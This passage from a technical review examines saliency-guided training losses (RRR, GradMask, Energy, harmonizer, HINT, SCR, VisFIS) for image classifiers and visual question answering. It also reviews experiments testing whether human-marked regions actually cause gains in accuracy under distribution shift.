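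The usual way to set $\lambda$ is to pick the value with the highest accuracy on held-out validation data, but if those data contain the same spurious cue, this favours a network that uses it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the two main terms of the loss are about equally large, which meant $\lambda = 1000$ in most of their experiments. Changing $\lambda$ by a factor of ten made little difference, but far larger values outweighed the classification term so much that the network predicted no better than chance.

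### Variants for scans and birds

Medical datasets are often small, and scans from different hospitals carry traces of the equipment. Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, penalize gradients outside the lesion, using outlines drawn on the scans. With $M = 1$ inside the lesion and 0 elsewhere, and $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_0$ as the outputs for "unhealthy" and "healthy", the version that they tested is

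$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \Big\| \frac{\partial\, |\hat{y}_1 - \hat{y}_0|}{\partial x} \odot (1 - M) \Big\|_2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel. A simpler version uses the gradient of $\hat{y}_1$ alone. Taking the difference spares features that raise both outputs equally, since these don't affect the decision.

Simpson and colleagues varied the size of the training set from 64 to 512 samples and published results for 64 samples on heart scans and 128 on the other kinds. Over 20 random seeds, the average test AUC rose from 0.809 to 0.836 on liver scans, from 0.776 to 0.783 on pancreatic tumours and from 0.864 to 0.877 on heart scans. On brain tumours it fell from 0.826 to 0.798. Simpson and colleagues summarize these results as an improvement of 1–3%, which leaves out the brain tumours. If the seeds count as independent runs, the fall is almost four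 standard errors, the clearest of the four changes. The rise on liver scans is a little under three standard errors, and the other two rises could easily be chance.

RRR leaves gradients inside the region alone. KC and Zhang (2021), in *Improving the trustworthiness of image classification models by utilizing bounding-box annotations*, penalize both sides of the box with separate weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1 \sum_{j \in M} \Big(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}}{\partial x_j}\Big)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{j \notin M} \Big(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}}{\partial x_j}\Big)^2.$$

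Setting $\lambda_1 = 0$ gives a close relative of RRR, and setting $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2$ gives the 1992 penalty, which ignores the box. The experiment used 11,788 photographs of birds, half of them for training and about a sixth for testing. It measured the share of test photographs for which a network named the right species and its saliency map also yielded a box that overlapped well with the human one. This share was 23.6% for ordinary training, 34.3% with separate weights, and 30% with equal weights, though the last figure varied a great deal between runs. Training with separate weights was also more accurate than ordinary training. However, it had an advantage in tuning, because the best weights could be picked from 196 pairs, against 14 settings for equal weights and one for ordinary training. If a penalty that ignores the box achieves much of the improvement, the human marks may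 matter less than they seem to. Other researchers have examined this possibility with randomly placed regions and with X-ray tests of RRR and GradMask.

### What each loss rewards

The localization term can take many forms, and earlier researchers had mostly tested theirs on simple or artificial images. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) compared four forms on ordinary photographs in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*. Let $A$ be the saliency map for a class, $A^+$ its positive part, and $M$ a grid that is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. A hat denotes a map divided by its largest absolute value.

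The Energy loss is the negative of the share of positive saliency inside the box:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Energy}} = -\frac{\sum M A^+}{\sum A^+}.$$

The fraction itself is relevance mass accuracy under another name, the energy pointing game, or EPG. The L1 loss is the average distance between the map and the box:

$$\mathcal{L}_{L1} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum \big|M - \hat{A}^+\big|,$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the map. RRR\* extends the RRR penalty to any differentiable saliency map:

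$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRR*}} = \sum (1-M)\,\hat{A}^2.$$

Per-pixel cross-entropy (PPCE) considers only the inside of the box:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPCE}} = -\frac{1}{\sum M}\sum M \log \hat{A}^+.$$

Take a map of four cells, with saliency 4 and 2 inside the box and 3 and 1 outside. The Energy score is (4 + 2)/10 = 0.6. For the other losses, divide everything by 4, which gives 1 and 0.5 inside and 0.75 and 0.25 outside. The RRR\* penalty is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The L1 loss is (0 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.25)/4 = 0.375. Changing one part of the map at a time separates the losses:

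| Inside the box | Outside | Energy score (higher is better) | RRR\* (lower is better) | L1 (lower is better) | PPCE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 | 3, 1 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.35 |
| 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 4, 4 | 3, 1 | 0.67 | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 8, 2 | 3, 1 | 0.71 | 0.156 | 0.313 | 0.69 |

Removing all saliency outside the box fully satisfies the Energy and RRR\* losses. The L1 loss stays above zero until the map fills the box evenly, including any grass in its corners. PPCE doesn't change when the outside is cleared, so it doesn't directly discourage reliance on spurious cues.

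In the last row, the strongest cell inside the box has doubled and the values outside it are unchanged, yet the RRR\* penalty has dropped by three quarters because dividing by the maximum shrinks the outside values. A network can therefore lower this penalty without depending any less on the background. This isn't true of the original RRR loss, which uses the gradients at their actual size.

### Photographs in their usual surroundings

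Rao and colleagues used PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, two collections of everyday photographs that can each contain several kinds of object. They measured classification by F1, and localization by EPG and intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area shared by the thresholded map and the box, divided by the total area they cover.

They started with networks pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned them on the new photographs in the usual way, and then fine-tuned them again with the joint loss. The networks were a standard ResNet-50, a variant for which integrated gradients require only one backward pass, and a B-cos network, whose architecture provides its own saliency map. They applied the localization term to maps of the input pixels in some runs and to maps of deeper layers in others. To limit computation, they penalized the map for only one randomly chosen object class per image at each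 step.

Comparing such networks is hard because one may classify better while another localizes better. For each combination of network, map, layer and loss, the researchers tried three values of $\lambda$ and kept every Pareto-best network from every epoch. A network is Pareto-best if no other candidate does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one. Plotting these networks shows how much F1 each combination loses for a given gain in localization.

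The Energy loss gave the best combinations of F1 and EPG for every type of network on both datasets. The L1 loss gave the best IoU with few exceptions, as expected, because it encourages saliency to fill the box. Some networks improved in both F1 and localization. The variant built for integrated gradients gained 1.4 points of F1 and 7.2 points of EPG in one configuration, and 1.4 points of F1 and 11.9 points of IoU in another. Some ordinary ResNet-50s also improved in both F1 and localization when the loss was applied at the final layer.

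Overall, though, networks that localized better tended to have lower F1. Rao and colleagues explain that the test photographs resemble the training photographs, so the surroundings remain informative. If people usually appear near bicycles in both sets, a network that ignores people has a harder time recognizing bicycles. Some networks improved on both measures, so the trade-off isn't strict, but these were the most favourable of many candidates. On VOC, each configuration gave 150 networks to choose from (50 epochs at each of three values of $\lambda$), so a gain of 1.4 points is probably somewhat inflated.

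The annotations can be few and rough. With boxes on 25 images, 1% of the VOC training data, the Energy loss raised EPG by up to 23 points while F1 fell by 0.3. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% had almost no effect on networks trained with the Energy loss but clearly hurt those trained with the L1 loss, which encourages attributions to fill the whole box.

### Birds on the wrong background

The same researchers also tested Waterbirds-100, a dataset of birds pasted onto misleading backgrounds. In the training data, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water, but in the test data, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on either. Only 1% of the training images had boxes. The researchers kept the same spurious cue in the validation data because a balanced validation set would have leaked information about the test data.

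With the Energy loss, the B-cos network's accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1%, and its overall accuracy from 68.7% to 71.2%. The L1 loss had a smaller effect, reaching 51.1% and 69.5%. The paper calls waterbirds on land the worst group, but its appendix shows that landbirds on water did worse:

| Test images | B-cos, ordinary | B-cos, Energy loss on input map | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, Energy loss on final layer |
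|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5% | 96.6% | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| Waterbird on land | 43.4% | 56.1% | 53.7% | 60.7% |
| Landbird on water | 37.2% | 40.4% | 39.6% | 56.1% |
| Overall | 68.7% | 71.2% | 70.8% | 78.1% |

Worst-group accuracy, the lowest group accuracy in each column, rose by only 3.2 points for the B-cos network, from 37.2% to 40.4%. That is still below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the network must often have followed the background. The ordinary ResNet-50 improved more, from 39.6% to 56.1%, but its results depended heavily on the choice of layer. When the Energy loss acted on its input map instead, accuracy on waterbirds on land fell to 47.9%.

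The shift in cues changed accuracy on the two familiar combinations by less than a percentage point in either direction, whereas accuracy fell more on VOC and COCO. One likely reason is that these networks still relied heavily on the background.

Rao and colleagues also reversed the task, training the B-cos network to classify the background and penalizing saliency on the bird. Overall accuracy rose from 80.1% to 83.6%, so the loss can shift a network towards the background as well as away from it.

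### Human maps on ImageNet

ImageNet is a harder test because networks trained on it already perform well, and its thousand classes give them many contextual cues to exploit. Two 2022 studies applied human-like maps at this scale and got different results on matched data.

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) used maps from an online game called ClickMe. Players marked the parts of an object that mattered for recognizing it while a network tried to name the object from those parts alone. The game produced maps for 196,499 ImageNet images. The maps tend to highlight parts such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, so they are more specific than a bounding box.

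The researchers measured alignment as the rank correlation between a network's gradient map and the human map, divided by the correlation among people, which was 0.66. Across 84 existing networks, alignment had recently fallen as accuracy rose. The most aligned network scored 38%, while the most accurate one, with 85.8% top-1 accuracy, scored 22%. A single average of all the human maps, used for every image, scored at least as well as half of the networks, because objects tend to be near the centre of the picture.

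Their training method, the neural harmonizer, adds this term to the classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| z\big(P_i(g)\big)^+ - z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^+ \big\|_2 .$$

$g$ is the network's gradient map, $\phi$ is the human map, and $P_i$ produces increasingly blurred and shrunken copies, so coarse matches count even if the pixels don't line up. The function $z$ rescales each map to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign keeps only the above-average parts. This rewards agreement about what is most important and ignores the overall size of the gradients.

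The largest gain was for a vision transformer (ViT), a network that splits an image into patches and learns how much weight to give each one. Its alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its top-1 accuracy improved by 4%. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures, but the smaller EfficientNetB0 gained hardly any accuracy. All four trained on the full ImageNet training set, though only part of it had human maps.

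This is some of the best evidence for a gain on matched data, but the size of the gain for the ViT is uncertain. Fel and colleagues checked that their training recipe without the added term reproduced the published accuracy of ResNet-50 and VGG-16. They report no such check for the ViT, so some of its 4% gain could come from the recipe. The ViT's attention rollout, a map based on how a transformer weights its patches, correlated with the human maps at 0.38 after harmonization and 0.393 without it. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the ViT combines information rather than which patches it weights most.

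The accuracy tests used only ImageNet-style photographs. In the closest thing to a test under distribution shift, people and networks classified objects as animal or non-animal from images that showed only the most important part of the object. The harmonized ViT needed to see about as much of the object as people did, and less than the ordinary ViT did.

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, tested shifted data directly. They fine-tuned seven finished transformers on just 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes, with outlines of the object. Their saliency map $R$ combines attention weights with gradients, and their loss has three parts:

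$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,\big[\,2\,\text{MSE}(R \odot \bar{S}, 0) + 0.3\,\text{MSE}(R \odot S, 1)\big] + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}}.$$

MSE is the mean squared error, $S$ is 1 on the object, and $\bar{S}$ is 1 on the background. The first term pushes background saliency towards zero, and the second, with a much smaller weight, pushes saliency on the object towards one. The last term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}}$, is a cross-entropy loss with the network's own prediction as the label. Without it, the maps came to resemble the outlines, but accuracy collapsed.

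The researchers also fine-tuned five of the transformers with RRR. The table shows average changes in top-1 accuracy, in percentage points. The RRR averages are calculated from the paper's results for each network.

| Test data | Human outlines (7 networks) | Automatic outlines (7 networks) | RRR (5 networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set (matched) | −0.8 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| ImageNet-v2 (newly collected, similar) | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
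| ImageNet-A (photographs that networks tend to get wrong) | +5.8 | +6.1 | +1.8 |
| ObjectNet (unusual backgrounds, angles and viewpoints) | +5.0 | +5.0 | +1.9 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | +2.7 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | +0.9 | +1.1 | −0.3 |

The two-cue example predicts this pattern of a small loss where the background is informative and larger gains where it isn't. The gains were smallest for drawings, which often have little or no background to ignore. Chefer and colleagues chose the highest learning rate that lowered validation accuracy by no more than 2–3%, so they accepted some loss on matched data in advance. RRR didn't lower validation accuracy for any of the five networks, but it gained much less on the shifted photographs. The researchers found its settings hard to tune for transformers, and it may have done better with more tuning.

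Fine-tuning with 1,500 outlines is a much smaller intervention than training with nearly 200,000 human maps, which may explain why only Fel and colleagues found a substantial gain on matched data. ClickMe maps also indicate which part of an object identifies it, whereas outlines only separate the object from its surroundings.

### Automatic marks and a failed transfer

The automatic outlines in the table, produced by a method that finds objects without human labels, worked as well as those drawn by people. *Learning to Look* (2025) goes further, taking its target maps from a model trained on images and text together and penalizing the KL divergence between the classifier's map and the target. This reduces the work of annotation, but it also trains the classifier on any mistakes the other model makes about which parts of an image matter.

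Marks can become more useful without outlining the object more tightly. A box around a bird trains the network to ignore the branch, but it doesn't help much in telling two species of sparrow apart. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) similarly finds that training with superficial target maps often fails to separate classes with closely related meanings. It therefore also uses information about the class labels to build the target maps, and reports consistent gains in performance and robustness.

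The method can also fail outright. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer towards human attention without a large drop in accuracy. But when it applied an equivalent procedure to a ResNet-50, using Grad-CAM maps, top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.3% to 68.7%, and the correlation between the network's maps and the human ones fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Since both got worse, the training apparently damaged the network rather than trading accuracy for interpretability. Fel and colleagues had improved a ResNet-50 on both measures with gradient maps and full training, so convolutional networks can benefit, but a procedure that suits one architecture may need to be redesigned for another.

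Higher accuracy among images with well-placed maps is also weak evidence. *Where Not to Learn* (2026), which trains with object outlines, points out that this association doesn't establish that the marked object caused the prediction. Easy photographs may produce both correct answers and well-placed maps.

### Chest X-rays and the strength of the penalty

Medical images remain a common application because doctors have already marked many of them. Recent work in this area has examined which output the map should explain. Because a two-class decision depends on the difference between the class scores, *Divisive Decisions* (2025) trains on the difference between the two classes' maps. GradMask's contrast version is based on the same reasoning.

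*Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (Faruqui and Dubey, May 2026) compared seven such choices on chest X-rays. In each of seven tasks, a network had to decide whether one condition, such as an enlarged heart, was present. Each task had about 1,000 to 3,000 images with the condition and an equal number without it. Across the seven tasks, four values of $\lambda$ and eight losses, counting ordinary cross-entropy, there were 224 trained networks.

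For images with the condition, the added loss takes the most salient half of the Grad-CAM map and measures how much of it lies outside the radiologists' boxes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} = 1 - \frac{\sum \hat{H}^+ M}{\sum \hat{H}^+},$$

where $\hat{H}^+$ is 1 for cells in the top half and 0 for the rest.

The paper describes accuracy as comparable to that of standard training. It compares the two directly for one condition, fluid around the lungs, using the lowest $\lambda$ of 0.25 and a map of the squared difference between the class scores. Validation accuracy converged to a similar level, with a peak about 1% lower than in standard training. Across all seven tasks, the median test accuracy stayed about the same as $\lambda$ rose from 0.25 to 1, but the mean drifted down and the spread widened, evidently because the stronger penalty reduced accuracy in a minority of networks. The scans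 all come from one dataset, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty would help at another hospital.

As $\lambda$ rose, the share of total saliency inside the boxes increased, as intended, but the share of the most salient half inside the boxes decreased, even though the loss was designed to raise it. Faruqui and Dubey interpret the change as a move from broad to more concentrated maps. The formula may be part of the problem. A cell's value jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is constant elsewhere, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and would provide no useful signal for backpropagation. The training code presumably used a smoother function, in which case the networks were optimizing a somewhat different quantity from the one in the paper.

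The choice of output had little effect on accuracy but a large effect on the maps. Differences between raw scores gave better-placed saliency than differences between probabilities, which hardly change once a network is confident. Using only the raw score for the condition, without subtracting the score for its absence, gave poor maps by every measure.

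## Testing whether the marked regions cause the accuracy gains

KC and Zhang got much of their improvement in localization from a penalty that ignored the bounding box, so it isn't clear what human marks contribute to accuracy. Adding a saliency loss also changes how closely a network fits its training examples and gives researchers more settings to tune. Either could change accuracy even if the marks were meaningless.

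If accuracy rises because a network relies on the marked region, marking the wrong region should eliminate the gain. Networks whose maps match the marked region more closely should also tend to be more accurate. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on questions about photographs and on chest X-rays.

### Random regions in visual question answering

In visual question answering (VQA), a network receives a photograph and a question about it, such as "Is this food sweet?", and picks an answer from a fixed set. It is a classifier with two inputs, and the question alone can be a spurious cue. If most yes/no questions in the training data have the answer "no", a network can do well by answering "no" without using the photograph. This strategy works poorly on the VQA-CPv2 dataset, where "no" is the more common answer in the training data and "yes" is more common in the test data. VQAv2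 contains the same questions in a different split, with matching answer frequencies in the training and test data.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined two saliency losses that had raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by 8 to 10 points. Both work on UpDn, a standard network that represents a photograph as a set of detected objects, each with its own list of numbers $v_i$. The saliency of object $i$ for an answer $a$ is the sum of the gradients over that list:

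$$S(a, v_i) = \sum_j \frac{\partial P(a \mid \text{image}, \text{question})}{\partial v_{ij}}.$$

HINT (Human Importance-Aware Network Tuning) compares the order of these scores with the order in which people rank the objects. Suppose people score a dog 0.9, a ball 0.4 and a fence 0.1, while the network's saliencies are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Only the dog and the ball are in the wrong order, so only that pair adds to the loss. SCR (Self-Critical Reasoning) only divides objects into important and unimportant ones. It penalizes the network if an unimportant object influences the correct answer more than an important one does, and also if the object that most supports the correct answer supports a wrong answer even more.

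Shrestha and colleagues kept the two losses and changed the marks. To mark irrelevant regions, they subtracted each human score from one, so the fence became the most important object. To mark random ones, they drew every score uniformly between 0 and 1, either once or again in every epoch. They fine-tuned a trained UpDn on the examples with human marks (9% of the training data for HINT) and averaged five runs of each version.

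| Fine-tuning | VQA-CPv2, training data | VQA-CPv2, test data (shifted) | VQAv2, validation data (matched) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human regions | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, fixed random regions | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| SCR, human regions | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| SCR, irrelevant regions | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
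| SCR, fixed random regions | 70.0% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| No regions, all answers marked wrong | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

On the shifted test data, the choice of regions changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Redrawing the random scores in every epoch made no difference. The differences between versions of the same loss were not statistically significant. The versions trained on human regions and those trained on wrong regions were both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

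The human marks may have had some value on matched data, since HINT lost about 3 points on VQAv2 with human regions and about 5 with random ones. But SCR showed no such difference, and every version did worse than the network without fine-tuning.

### Weakening the learned answer frequencies

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the losses act as regularizers, which keep the network from overfitting to the answer frequencies in the training data. This would explain why accuracy fell on the training data and on VQAv2, where those frequencies are useful, and rose on VQA-CPv2, where they are misleading.

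To test the explanation, they designed a loss that involves no regions at all. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) scores each possible answer separately as right or wrong, and the new loss adds a second term that treats every answer as wrong:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{BCE}(P, A) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(P, 0),$$

where $P$ is the list of scores for all answers and $A$ marks the correct ones. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 to 48.9%, about as much as HINT and SCR did, and lowered accuracy on VQAv2 less.

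The results by question type also fit this explanation. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with HINT and human regions, to 66.9% with fixed random regions, and to 69.8% with the loss that uses no regions. Questions about numbers depend heavily on finding the right objects, but accuracy on them went from 12.0% before fine-tuning to between 11.3% and 13.9% after it.

Such a rise can happen without the network using the photograph any better. Suppose the photograph adds 1.0 to the score for "yes" and the wording of the question adds 1.5 to the score for "no", so the network answers "no". If fine-tuning cuts the wording's contribution to 0.5, the answer changes to "yes" even though the photograph still contributes 1.0.

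It is less clear why marking every answer as wrong should weaken the wording's contribution in particular. Suppose "no" is correct for 70% of a group of training questions that the network can't tell apart. Ordinary training then favours scores of 0.7 for "no" and 0.3 for "yes". The new loss replaces each favoured score $q$ with $q/(1+\lambda)$, which gives 0.35 and 0.15 when $\lambda = 1$, so "no" still scores higher. A network that fully minimized the new loss would therefore give the same answers as before. The gain presumably comes from changes that occur during the short fine-tuning (eight epochs here), before the network reaches that minimum, but the experiments don't track these changes. "Regularization" therefore describes the results well but doesn't yet fully explain them.

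These experiments show that HINT and SCR do not raise accuracy on VQA-CPv2 in the way their designers intended. They are weaker evidence about networks that do rely on the relevant objects, because the networks tested seldom did. Even after training with human-marked regions, the most influential object was among the three most relevant ones for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's. The spurious cue in these experiments was also in the question, so marking the photograph could not separate it from the useful evidence. Marking the bird does separate them in a test such as Waterbirds-100, where the cue is in the background.

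### Chest X-rays with a reversed cue

Chest X-rays allow a more direct test because the cue is in the image. *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) starts from the assumption that networks that generalize well have maps that highlight the right anatomy. The team included the developers of GradMask, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

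One task was to detect an enlarged heart in images from two medical centres. In the training data, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one centre, and in the validation and test data 90% came from the other. A network that predicts the condition from the centre therefore does well in training and badly in the test. The marked region was only a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the centres' images differ noticeably. The other task was to detect pneumonia, with boxes drawn by experts. The researchers made the disease correlate with the view (whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front) and again reversed the correlation in the validation and test data. They also built a version of each dataset without any such correlation.

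Besides GradMask and RRR, they tested a new method, ActDiff, which uses the marked region without computing a saliency map. For each image $x$, it makes a copy $x_{\text{masked}}$ by shuffling the pixels outside the region. This destroys any pattern there but keeps the same range of brightness. The loss compares the network's internal activations $o_l$ at one layer for the two versions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \big\| o_l(x_{\text{masked}}) - o_l(x) \big\|_2.$$

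If the activations depend on something at the edge of the image, shuffling the edge changes them and increases the penalty. Training can reduce the penalty by making the network insensitive to everything outside the region.

A control experiment used the shuffled copies as ordinary training images, with no added loss, and then tested the network on intact images. The table shows averages over ten random seeds. Overlap is the IoU between the marked region and the most salient pixels of an integrated gradients map, measured on the data with the reversed tie.

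| Training | Heart: AUC, tie reversed | Heart: overlap | Heart: AUC, no tie | Pneumonia: AUC, tie reversed | Pneumonia: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC, no tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
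| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

On the heart images, GradMask and ActDiff improved both accuracy and overlap. But the control was the most accurate on average, and its maps highlighted the shoulders even more than the ordinary network's maps did. This can happen because a network trained only on shuffled edges can't learn to recognize the centre from them. It also isn't trained to ignore intact edges, so they may still affect its output.

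The mismatch between map quality and accuracy was greater on pneumonia. The ordinary network's AUC of 0.20 is far below chance because it relied on the view, which now predicted the wrong answer. ActDiff had the highest AUC, 0.68, and the lowest overlap, 0.02. GradMask had the best input-gradient maps, with an overlap of 0.17 against 0.10 for ordinary training, but its AUC of 0.49 is no better than guessing. It seems to have stopped relying on the view without learning to recognize pneumonia.

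Where the data had no tie, none of the methods gave a meaningful gain, and ActDiff did considerably worse than ordinary training. This agrees with the regularization account and the two-cue example, which both predict gains only where the cue misleads.

The same researchers also made artificial pictures in which the network had to count crosses, but a small box in one corner gave away the answer. On these pictures, better maps did go with higher accuracy. A saliency map can show that a network relies on a box in a corner, but the difference between two hospitals' equipment may affect the whole image, including the marked region. In that case, moving the saliency into the region wouldn't remove the cue.

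### How much the tuning matters

The choice of $\lambda$ makes some of the X-ray results hard to interpret. For RRR, the search selected 0.0001, the lowest value allowed, on both datasets with a tie. The highest value allowed was 10, whereas Ross and colleagues used 1000 in most of their experiments. The network labelled RRR was probably close to an ordinary network with a different learning rate, so its AUC of 0.57 on the heart images is weak evidence of how RRR would perform at its recommended strength.

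ActDiff has the opposite problem. In a later, wider search on the pneumonia data, the chosen penalty weight was about $10^{-12}$, and the AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary network. Viviano and colleagues suspect that even tiny weights have a strong effect when the marked regions are small. But a penalty with that weight should be almost zero, so a more likely cause is some other difference in training, such as a learning rate almost 600 times lower than the ordinary network's, or a side effect of passing shuffled images through the network. If so, ActDiff's gain on pneumonia may have had little to do with its penalty.

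The researchers had also picked the settings using validation data with the tie reversed, as in the test data. In practice, people often don't have such data. When the validation data had the same tie as the training data, with $\lambda$ fixed at 1 and five seeds, GradMask still helped on the heart images (0.74 against 0.64 for ordinary training), and so did training on shuffled copies (0.78). On pneumonia, every method scored below chance, and the shuffled-copy control scored highest at 0.43.

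Viviano and colleagues conclude that a well-placed map is unreliable evidence of generalization, though they limit this conclusion to small medical datasets with large shifts. They also point out that a network can learn a pattern inside the marked region and then respond to the same pattern outside it.

### Losses that need the correct regions

HINT and SCR may have failed to use the human marks because their losses were poorly chosen. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) combined four objectives with the usual classification loss. They used the same UpDn network, whose inputs are detected objects, and hid an object by replacing its numbers with −1. To make matched and shifted test data, they grouped questions by their first few words and divided each group unevenly between the two sets.

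Their most controlled dataset, CLEVR-XAI, has computer-generated scenes with the relevant objects marked exactly. Using the correct regions raised accuracy from 71.4% to 72.8% on matched data and from 36.8% to 43.8% on shifted data, while using random regions lowered it from the same starting points to 69.7% and 33.3%. Results were similar on GQA, a set of questions about real photographs. Accuracy on both kinds of test data rose by about 3 points with the correct regions and fell by about 2 with random ones.

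Regularization alone can't easily explain this. If it did, weakening the influence of answer frequencies should reduce accuracy on matched data, as it did on VQAv2, and random regions should work about as well as the correct ones. Part of the gain on CLEVR-XAI came from masking in general. A network trained on randomly masked scenes, without any marks, reached 39.1% on the shifted data, which accounts for 2.3 of the 7.0 points and leaves 4.7 for the marks. A saliency guided method in the same comparison, apparently the one that Ismail and colleagues introduced, reached only 37.7%. Using gradients to choose what to mask therefore had no advantage over choosing at random, although the two losses differ in other ways.

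Ying and colleagues also tested each objective on its own and then gave random regions to one objective at a time while the other three kept the correct ones:

| Objective | What it rewards | Shifted accuracy, this objective alone | Shifted accuracy, all four, random regions for this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The right answer when only the marked objects are visible | 40.9% | 36.7% |
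| Uncertainty | Nearly equal probabilities for all answers when only unmarked objects are visible | 38.3% | 41.9% |
| Invariance | Saliency near zero on unmarked objects | 38.9% | 44.2% |
| Alignment | A saliency map similar to the human scores | 41.6% | 39.6% |

Labels alone gave 36.8% accuracy, and all four objectives with the correct regions gave 43.8%. Sufficiency depends most on correct marks. If a question is about a red cube and the training hides the cube, the network has to learn an answer that the visible objects don't support. The full method's result with random regions therefore reflects both the harm from wrong marks and the loss of useful ones.

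The invariance objective, which is the closest to RRR and GradMask, did at least as well with random regions as with the correct ones. Ying and colleagues also tested a version of GradMask's penalty, and it didn't significantly improve on training without marks on any of the three VQA datasets. Penalizing saliency outside the marked regions seems to benefit much less from human marks than training the network to answer from the marked objects does.

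### When a human-like map predicts a correct answer

Even for the successful networks, the results don't support the prediction that better maps bring better accuracy. On CLEVR-XAI, the full method was more accurate than ordinary training, but its maps had a lower rank correlation with the human scores (0.23 versus 0.29). Across all the UpDn networks on this dataset, accuracy was only weakly correlated with average agreement with human scores (0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19).

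Ying and colleagues argue that a map's agreement with human scores matters only when the map is also faithful. They sorted about four million predictions by how well each map did on removal tests. Among the most faithful maps, predictions were correct about 90% of the time when the map agreed fully with the human scores, and about 12.5% of the time when it agreed least. Among unfaithful maps, agreement had essentially no relationship with correctness.

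This may help explain why improved maps predict accuracy so poorly. A saliency loss can change the map without changing what the network depends on, and then there is no reason for accuracy to change. Ying and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the data don't establish the causal direction.

They also checked whether measures of reliance on the right objects help forecast accuracy on shifted data. Accuracy on matched data alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on shifted data. Adding the three measures that match their sufficiency, invariance and uncertainty objectives lowered the correlation to 0.852, so the measures did not improve the forecast.

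### Missing objects and mislabelled marks

Another defence of saliency losses is that the data are at fault. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, observe that networks such as UpDn receive the output of an object detector, which often misses or misidentifies objects. If a question asks about a cow but the detector has found only a horse in that part of the picture, marking that object trains the network to answer "cow" from input that describes a horse. In their GQA data, the input contained everything needed to answer the question in only 30% of training examples and about 27% of test examples. The usual method of transferring marks, which matches boxes by their overlap, also selected 5.4 objects per question on average, although only 2.6 had the right content.

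They replaced the detector's numbers with word codes for each object's name and attributes, which made errors easy to find and correct. Then they repaired the training inputs by adding missing objects and correcting wrong names, and marked only objects with the right content. The test inputs kept their errors, but a separate score covered only the questions whose relevant objects the detector had fully recognized. The table shows how much each loss changed UpDn's accuracy on shifted data, compared with UpDn trained on the same inputs without that loss.

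| Loss | Unrepaired training inputs, all test questions | Repaired training inputs, fully recognized questions |
|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | +0.9 points | +6.3 points |
| Alignment of attention weights | −0.9 points | +3.6 points |
| SCR | −0.3 points | +1.8 points |
| HINT | −1.4 points | +1.6 points |

On the same questions, repairing the inputs raised accuracy by 6.6 points without any saliency loss, so better data helped about as much as VisFIS did.

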